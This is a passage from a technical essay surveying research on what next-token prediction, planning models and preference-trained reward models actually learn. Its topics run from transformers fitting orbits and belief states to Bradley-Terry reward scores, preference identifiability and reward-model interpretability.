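Orbits allow a harder test because people can predict them well in two ways. Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton calculated a gravitational force and worked out how it changes the planet's motion. For a single planet circling a much heavier sun, both methods give the same path.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. To find out what it had learned, they trained it a little further on a new task and looked at how it generalized. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn to predict force.

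The transformer failed this test. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the strength of the force in many systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law for a comparison program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

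Orbits carry limited information about force, but this doesn't explain the result. In Newton's theory, a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a heavy sun, so doubling that mass would double the force but leave the recorded positions almost unchanged. For the solar system test, however, the researchers scaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do reveal their masses, and got similar results.

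A better explanation is that training never required the network to compute forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so fitting ellipses was enough. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that transformers do fit ellipses. They first identified a problem with the original network's input, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighboring bins as unrelated symbols. A linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly from the network's learned representations of these symbols ($R^2$ = 0.86). So they gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to make the transformers robust, and varied how many past positions each could use.

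| Past positions available | Probe for force ($R^2$) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Restricting the transformer's memory to two positions led it to represent the Newtonian force almost perfectly. With 100 positions, it represented Kepler's ellipse instead and predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting networks for accuracy would therefore have favored Kepler's description over Newton's here.

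Liu and colleagues think the network with the Newtonian description is the one that found the mechanism. The two networks' descriptions are consistent with each other, though. The sun's gravity has the same strength in every simulation, so two successive positions are enough to work out both the force and the ellipse. The researchers used probes to measure which quantities were easy to read from the networks, but they didn't change those quantities to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. They suspect that a network using forces would do better in situations unlike its training data. Adding a second heavy star would be a good test, because the planet would still obey Newton's law but would no longer follow an ellipse.

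### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

If prediction doesn't determine the whole hidden world, we can ask what it does determine. The clearest answers come from artificial data whose source researchers know exactly. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the symbols can keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. After a symbol $x$, the observer updates the belief state $\eta$ by Bayes' rule:

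$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a machine that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Suppose an observer starts without knowing where in the pattern the machine is. If the first two symbols are 0 and 1, the random digit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, the machine is equally likely to be about to emit the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. An observer who remembered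 only the odds for the next symbol couldn't distinguish the two cases, and would soon make worse predictions.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Plotted as points in a triangle, its belief states form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the probabilities of the three hidden states reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fractal disappeared.

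Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is their exclusive or. Many of its 36 belief states have the same odds for the next symbol, yet the transformer represented them differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The pattern was visible only when the researchers combined all the layers.

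This seems to conflict with the later Othello results of Vafa and colleagues. Their networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves, and when the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, even wrong reconstructions often had the right legal moves. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on a simplified analysis, in which next-token training mainly makes internal states more similar when they share the same next-step prediction. Teoh and colleagues add that a transformer can look back at earlier tokens at any step, so training doesn't require it to keep a complete summary of the past in its current state. They propose also training the network to make its next internal state predictable from the current one and the next token. They prove that a network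 that does both tasks perfectly must have a belief state at each step.

The two findings are also about different things. A linear map can find a distinction that is spread across many layers, even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning a new task. Shai and colleagues' transformers learned tiny processes almost perfectly, but networks trained on Othello or ordinary text don't learn the processes behind their data that well.

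Even a perfect belief state may not be about the machine that produced the data. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and they expect a transformer to represent the smallest one. For a record of turns and readings like that of locks A and B, the smallest would be the two-state machine, whichever lock produced the record.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, took this further with a process that a single quantum bit can generate but no finite hidden Markov model can. After training on its symbols, transformers and recurrent networks had internal states that matched the geometry of the quantum description with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, compared with at most 0.56 for a classical approximation. The networks ran on ordinary computers and the data were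 ordinary sequences, so it would be strange to say that the networks had discovered a quantum object behind the data. Riechers and colleagues stress that the states in the quantum description are not always sets of probabilities for hidden states, though they always give probabilities for future observations. It is therefore safer to interpret the networks' internal states as predictions of future observations than as beliefs about the process's hidden state.

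Prediction training also doesn't determine how a network arranges this information. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs they had merged into single tokens. A perfect predictor could track the five processes jointly in 242 dimensions or separately in 10. The transformers ended up using about 10. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, so that separate tracking lost information, the transformers still tracked them separately at first and added dimensions later. Some of the structure in a world model therefore comes from the network's tendency to represent things in separate parts, and early in training that tendency can make its predictions worse.

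### A second look at the triangle

The first experiments with belief states didn't test whether the transformer used them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) shifted the original Mess3 network's internal state along the directions given by the linear map, and the network's predictions hardly changed.

The fault was in the probe. For each independent direction in the activations, fitting a probe gives the weight

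$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov measures how closely the direction varies with the belief, $\sigma^2$ is how much the activations vary along it, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has $\lambda = 0$. If the activations barely vary along some direction, the probe divides by a number close to zero, so even a faint correlation gets an enormous weight.

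With a suitable penalty, the probe was about 40 times less accurate at reading beliefs, but the error in the network's predictions after interventions fell by a factor of about 110. The penalized probe also did almost as well as a method that searches directly for directions that work in interventions. So the network uses something like a belief state, though the most accurate probe was almost at right angles to it.

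But this test can't settle whether the model's internal state represents the machine's hidden state or only the odds for the next symbol. In Mess3, each belief state gives different odds for the next symbol, and a fixed linear map converts between the two. An intervention that changes "the machine is probably in state A" therefore also changes "the next symbol will probably be A", and the test measured only the next symbol. The "exclusive or" process would be a better test, because there different belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol.

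There is much less evidence from large language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for similar shapes and found only one cluster of features for which both prediction and intervention supported the interpretation.

### Planning with states that need not match the world

Some systems don't have to predict observations. Google DeepMind's *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans its moves with a learned model. One network turns the current observation into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and a reward. A third uses each hidden state to predict which moves are promising and the value, which is the total reward that will follow. MuZero can then explore many sequences of moves without making any of them.

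*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's training corrects only the predicted rewards, values and moves. The hidden states have no target of their own, so they don't have to match the states of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Beyond requiring the hidden states to support these predictions, MuZero's developers placed no constraint on what they mean.

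*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes what such training can determine. Given a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and a function $v$ that gives each state a value, planners calculate the expected reward plus the value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A learned model is value equivalent to the environment if both give the same result for every policy and every value function in a chosen set.

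Suppose a warehouse robot takes a lift that goes to floor 1 or floor 3 with equal probability. Floors 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 5 and 10 to the robot. A model in which the lift always goes to floor 2 gives the correct expected value, 5, though the lift never stops there. The model is wrong about the lift if we read its state as "floor 2", but right if we read it as "somewhere worth 5 on average".

A new task could expose the difference. If the robot needs a charger and the only one is on floor 2, the model overestimates the lift's value. In general, each policy or value function we add rules out some models, and if we keep adding them, only the true one is left. MuZero's training covers far fewer policies and value functions than that would take. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild assumption, minimizing a variant of MuZero's training error also makes its model match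 the environment on the value of the policy that generated the data. But according to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), guaranteeing the best possible plan requires a model that evaluates all deterministic policies correctly. In that paper's experiments, MuZero's model was often poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had trained on, and its search partly compensated by favoring familiar moves.

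### Extracting a model from choices

The lift example suggests that a system with enough different goals couldn't get by with a convenient fiction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem to this effect. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions, and they assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
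- every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change;
- there are at least two actions, and the agent's choices aren't random;
- for every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem provides a way to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

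$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the agent always does as well as possible ($\delta = 0$) and the true probability is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of up to 51 steps and at most 0.05 for goals of up to 201 steps. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the error with 51 steps could be 0.02, twice the probability itself.

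The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. To find out how likely a push is to open a stiff door, we ask a robot to bring about either "at most $k$ of the next 100 pushes open the door" or "more than $k$ do", and have it signal its choice with its first move. If a push works 70% of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switch when $k$ is around 70. We can estimate the probability from the switching point without looking inside the robot or asking what it believes.

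The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In their experiment with 20 states and five actions, the extracted model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The extraction worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. Real agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) derives guarantees for individual transitions instead of the whole environment.

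The theorem does not cover locks A and B. It assumes that the robot can see the full state, which is false if the robot sees only the sensor, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. The theorem also takes the meanings of the goals as given. The experimenters have already defined success as the door actually opening, so the only open question is whether the probabilities are right.

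Extracting a world model from an agent doesn't settle whether the model was in the agent or only describes its choices. A classic theorem by Leonard Savage shows that if an agent's preferences are consistent enough, we can describe it as having certain beliefs and desires, whether or not those beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues note that one might even assign a world model to an agent that acts at random. But the model their own theorem yields has to be close to the truth. An agent couldn't succeed at so many goals by luck, so information about the environment must have shaped its choices.

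That still doesn't show that anything inside the agent stands for the probabilities. A table that lists the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's assumptions, and we could extract an accurate model from it, but no entry in the table is about how often a push opens the door. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An interpretationist might reply that this is enough, since the best overall account of the agent's behavior credits it with accurate expectations about doors.

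Interventions can distinguish an agent that looks up its choices in a table from one that has an internal record of how often a push works. Changing one table entry changes the agent's choice for one goal and one history. Changing the internal record should shift the agent's choices across many goals at once, including goals it has never had before, and all in the direction that suits the new probability.

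## What preference training fixes in a reward model

Developers usually want a reward model to score how good a response is, but its training data record only which of two responses somebody preferred. If two accounts of what makes a response good lead to the same choices, the data support both equally.

### From choices to scores

A training example consists of a prompt $x$, two responses and a label for the one that an annotator chose. To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

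$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The two answers about mitochondria scored 1.23 and −0.92, so the formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one about 90% of the time.

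Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the model of the annotator behind this formula. The annotator has a utility for each response, $u$ for $y$ and $u'$ for the other. Each comparison adds random noise to both utilities, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. For a suitable kind of noise, the chance of picking $y$ is $\sigma((u-u')/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the size of the noise. Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves this chance unchanged, so researchers set $\tau$ to 1. A lead therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, and a hurried annotator with the same opinions would produce smaller leads.

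Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of this loss, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss for the mitochondria answers is 0.11. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 2.26, and training would move the two scores closer together.

If we add 5 to both scores, they become 6.23 and 4.08. The difference is still 2.15, so the predicted choice and the loss stay the same. We can add a different constant for each prompt without affecting the fit, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. If an answer about cells scores higher than an answer about taxes, that is no evidence that the answer about cells is better.

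The constant also makes no difference when developers use the scores to tune a language model in the standard way. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that this tuning aims at:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the original model's probabilities, $\beta$ controls how much the scores change them, and $Z_x$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt multiplies their weights by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z_x$. But developers who discarded every response scoring below zero, whatever the prompt, would be relying on constants that training didn't fix.

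According to earlier work summarized in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), enough data will recover the true utilities up to a constant if people choose as the formula describes. The comparisons also have to link the responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data would not determine whether the best poem beats the worst recipe.

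### Reward or long-run value

People often choose something for what it will lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them but choose them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. In the paper's terms, the reward is what Alice wants for its own sake, and a situation's value includes the rewards she expects to follow.

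Their main example has three states, which we can set in the warehouse. A robot waits for deliveries, and at each step there is a 1% chance that a van arrives and the robot picks up the key. Holding the key gives a reward of -1 per step. Letting the driver in gives a reward of 100, and then the robot goes back to waiting. The table gives the reward of each state and its long-run value relative to waiting, assuming that the robot always opens the door as soon as it can.

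| State | Reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the key | −1 | 97 |
| Letting the driver in | 100 | 99 |

If people compare short clips of the robot, they will prefer one that ends with the robot holding the key to one that ends with it waiting, because the key means the driver will soon be inside. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues studied what happens if people instead take account of the final state's value. They proved that the learned reward then equals the long-run value plus a constant, provided the comparisons are between single steps and connect all the states.

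A robot that maximizes this learned reward picks up the key and holds it forever. Holding the key earns 97 at every step, while opening the door sends the robot back to a long wait and earns less than 2 per step on average. Under the true reward, a robot that holds the key forever gets −1 per step, the worst average possible. The robot would still never open the door if the learned reward's only error were giving 5 for holding the key.

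Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models to mix reward and value less tidily than their definition requires. Similarly, chatbot annotators may choose a response that asks a good clarifying question because a good answer will probably follow. A chatbot tuned on their choices might then keep asking questions.

The learned numbers are incorrect as rewards but match long-run value exactly. The robot fails because it plans as if they were rewards. The guard made the same kind of mistake by taking a true message about the sensor as a message about the bolt.

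### An estimate of quality or a summary of choices

We can read any reward model's score in two ways. On the representational reading, the score estimates how good a response is, in the ordinary sense of "good". This estimate can be wrong even if it predicts every choice, because people sometimes choose the worse response. On the interpretational reading, the score summarizes choices, so a high score means that people like the annotators tend to pick such a response. When they pick a bad response, the high score is correct, and the mistake is translating it as "good response". The score can still be wrong if it doesn't match their choices.

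Decision theorists have a related dispute about utilities, the numbers that Savage's theorem uses to describe the desires of a person with consistent preferences. Realists think utilities measure something in the person's mind, such as the strength of a desire, that helps explain the person's choices. Others think such people merely choose as if they were maximizing a utility. On this as-if view, saying that someone chose tea because it had more utility explains nothing, since it only means that the person prefers tea.

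De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says the economist's utility function just represents a ranking numerically, but takes people's values to be psychological facts. In one example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccine because it prevents the flu.

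De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an outcome's value to a person as its intrinsic value plus the difference the person thinks it makes to the chances of other things they care about. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 50 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 3 to her, and nothing if she learns that it doesn't work. An observer who knows her reasons can predict this change, but one who knows only the values 50 and 3 can't. This is a good argument for realism about people, although the as-if theorist can reply that Miriam's choices after hearing the news would reveal the same thing.

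A theorist's position in one dispute doesn't fully determine their position in the other. An as-if theorist posits no inner utility for the score to estimate, and so naturally treats the score as a summary of choices. But the same theorist can agree that mitochondria don't build proteins and that an answer claiming they do is bad. A realist may take the score to estimate how much the annotators value a response, which can differ from its quality. If annotators sincerely like a flattering falsehood, a high score correctly estimates how much they value the answer but overstates its quality.

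### Wants and mistakes

A realist who hopes to infer what people want from their choices has to allow for their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate wants from mistakes. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which captures what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$, and any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$ fits it.

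Suppose an annotator always picks the longer of two responses. All of these explanations fit:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Long responses | Picks whatever is best by that standard |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer response regardless |
| Short responses | Picks whatever is worst by that standard |
| Accurate responses | Mistakes length for accuracy |

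Any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do. It holds even if the observer also has a perfect model of the environment. Without some assumption about the planner, a system that tries to serve the person has no safe policy, because for every policy, some reward function makes the system's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

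We would normally dismiss the idea that the annotator wants short responses and always fails to get them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't justify dismissing it. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behavior, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behavior. The first three explanations in the table add almost nothing to such a description, so they are about as simple as possible. A sensible account of a real person has to describe both wants and biases, so it is probably more complex. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner turns any sensible account into an equally simple one in which the person wants the opposite.

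This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. But Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think that no ordinary language would favor that account. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about wants or planners that we can't get from observation. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

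The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that annotators make random mistakes but no systematic ones, which is why training appears to leave little more than a constant in the reward undetermined. Real annotators do have systematic habits, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without further restrictions, the same choices fit a continuum of explanations that differ in what people value, how attentive they are and what they choose by default.

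Suppose an annotator who reflected carefully would favor an accurate answer by 1 on the formula's scale. In a hurry, the annotator gives accuracy half that weight and favors concise answers by 0.8. A concise but less accurate answer then scores 0.3 higher, and the annotator picks it 57% of the time. If the habit is consistent, the Bradley-Terry scores can fit these choices perfectly and still rank the two answers in the wrong order.

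The web post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with a pair of physical theories that make exactly the same predictions, so that no data will ever favor one and it doesn't matter which we use. The choice does matter with preferences, because a system that acts on the view that the annotator wants long responses will write long ones, and one that acts on the view that the annotator wants accurate responses won't.

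When several reward functions fit the feedback, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does least badly in the worst case. They note that most methods instead pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Suppose a robot can take route A or route B, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and we know only that a person prefers B. The difference in reward could be anything from 0 to 1, so the safest estimate is 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5. If we also know that the person chooses B 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the difference at about 0.49.

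This resembles the guard's policy of relying only on conclusions that hold under every permitted meaning of "locked". It has the same weakness, since someone must first decide what to permit. If the permitted reward functions include both the sensible one and its opposite, no behavior is good under both.

### A cycle of preferences

Even if every annotator chose exactly as the formula describes, the scores might not fit a group of them. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses to one prompt. On average, annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each with probability 2/3. Three annotators with consistent rankings produce this cycle if one ranks the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ from best to worst, another ranks them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the third ranks them $y_3, y_1, y_2$.

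| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| 2 | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_1$ |
| 3 | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, annotators 1 and 2 prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century as a problem for majority voting.

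By the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores has to equal the log-odds of the choice, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a probability of 2/3, that is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Going once around the cycle, the log-odds add up to

$$\log 2 + \log 2 + \log 2 = 3 \log 2 \approx 2.08$$

But the differences between any three scores cancel:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 0$$

So no scores can fit all three comparisons. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, which predicts a probability of 1/2 for each comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves more generally that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle.

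Dong and colleagues measure a reward model's failure by its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true average probabilities. They show that this excess has exactly two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{disagreement no score can express}}$$

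Here $D$ is a standard measure of how far one probability is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. $\bar p$ is the true average probability of a choice, $\Delta r$ is the difference between the scores, and $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that look the same to the final scoring layer. The label on the second part is accurate only for the best possible scores, because badly fitted scores also add to that part.

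In the example, each response has two features, with values (1, 0) for $y_1$, (0, 1) for $y_2$ and (1, 1) for $y_3$. If the reward model's internal state contains only the first feature, the model can't distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$ and must give them the same score. Averaging then turns every probability into 1/2 and hides the cycle. If the internal state contains both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The table shows the excess loss for each comparison of two different responses, assuming the best possible scores.

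| Features in the internal state | Information lost | Disagreement no score can express | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer internal state doesn't improve the fit here. It only moves the error from one column to the other.

Dong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and people's judgments of chatbot conversations. They represented the responses in increasing detail and fitted one score to each group of responses with the same representation. With more detail, less information was lost but the disagreement increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

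A more detailed representation can't make the best possible fit to the same data worse, because the scoring layer can always give the extra detail no weight. If the total error rises, the cause must be partly in how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. The trade-off between the two kinds of error seems solid, but it doesn't by itself justify giving reward models less information.

The cycle matters whether the score is read as a summary of choices or as an estimate of quality. Three equal scores summarize the choices inaccurately, and the excess loss measures how inaccurately. As estimates of quality, the scores may be right, if the responses are equally good and the annotators just have different tastes, or they may be wrong, if one response is better and two of the annotators have misjudged it. The cycle also poses a problem for a realist about utility, because each annotator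 has a ranking but the group has none for the scores to estimate.

### What reward models contain

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined what ten public reward models had learned. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in reward models built on Google's Gemma language models and 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama.

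Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, scored words very differently. The Gemma model scored variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, but it also gave "homosexuals" nearly the lowest score of all. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups get low scores because they often appear in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data.

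Annotators probably never compared "homosexuals" with a fragment of code as answers to this question. The interpretational reading therefore has to treat the score as a prediction of what people would choose, rather than a summary of choices they made. Such a prediction can be badly wrong, as this one probably is.

Changing the question gives some evidence about what the scores measure. If they measured how good the thing named is, asking for the worst thing ever should reverse the order, but it did so only in part. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. The scores seem to reflect how well a word answers the question. Common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers allowed for whether a word was positive or negative, common words still scored higher in eight of the ten reward models for "worst", but in only two for "best".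 How common a word is has little to do with how well it answers the question, so the researchers suspect that the effect comes from the underlying language models.

The 2025 study found only weak evidence that the underlying language model mattered after accounting for each reward model's place on a leaderboard. The 2026 study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues provides much stronger evidence. They used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words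 and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

The same difference appears in the language models' own probabilities before any reward training. To compare two language models directly, the researchers used the tuning formula in reverse. If we treat the second model as a tuned version of the first, the reward that would have produced it is

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + k \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

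where $k$ is a positive number and $c(x)$ is the familiar constant for each prompt. They gave less weight to tokens that both models considered very unlikely. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". Nobody made Llama by rewarding Gemma for saying "Freedom", of course. This reward is a pure case of as-if utility, and it shows how little we learn about a system's history or workings from the fact that some reward function fits it.

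Christian, Thompson and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. Reward models based on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

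Identical choices and identical training can therefore produce different scores. The difference comes from pretraining and appears where the preference data do little to constrain the scores. On the representational reading, one such reward model represents "love" as the better answer and another represents "freedom" as better, so at most one of them is right. On the interpretational reading, they extend the same choices in different ways, and asking more people would show which extension is more accurate.

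### Features inside the score

Scoring single words tests only a reward model's outputs, but sparse autoencoders can be used to study its internal states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers try to work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features, $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight. They had the language model GPT-4o describe the features, and it described one with a positive weight as "ethical considerations" and one with a negative weight as "harmful actions and advice". The design didn't hurt performance, and their largest version scored 73.6 on a standard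 benchmark, higher than all the other reward models in their comparison.

They also took the feature most associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight $w_i$ by a constant and checked the scores on another dataset. The scores of preferred responses to safety questions rose, while other scores, including those of rejected responses to the same questions, hardly changed. Changing $w_i$ always changes the score of every text in which the feature is active. The test showed that the feature was active in the right texts, even in data they hadn't used to choose it.

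This is evidence that the feature distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones, but not that it represents safety, since it might be responding to the wording of polite refusals. The descriptions can also be loose. For example, one of the published texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. The descriptions are translations, like the labels on the Othello board, and others might fit the same texts better.

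Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to identify the training examples that affect a reward model's performance on safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses and looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two. Of these, they kept 32 that GPT-4o had rated most relevant to safety. On a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time. They then used the 32 features to rank the training pairs. When they reversed the labels of a small number of top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models, performance fell sharply on safety but barely changed on ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs improved performance on safety.

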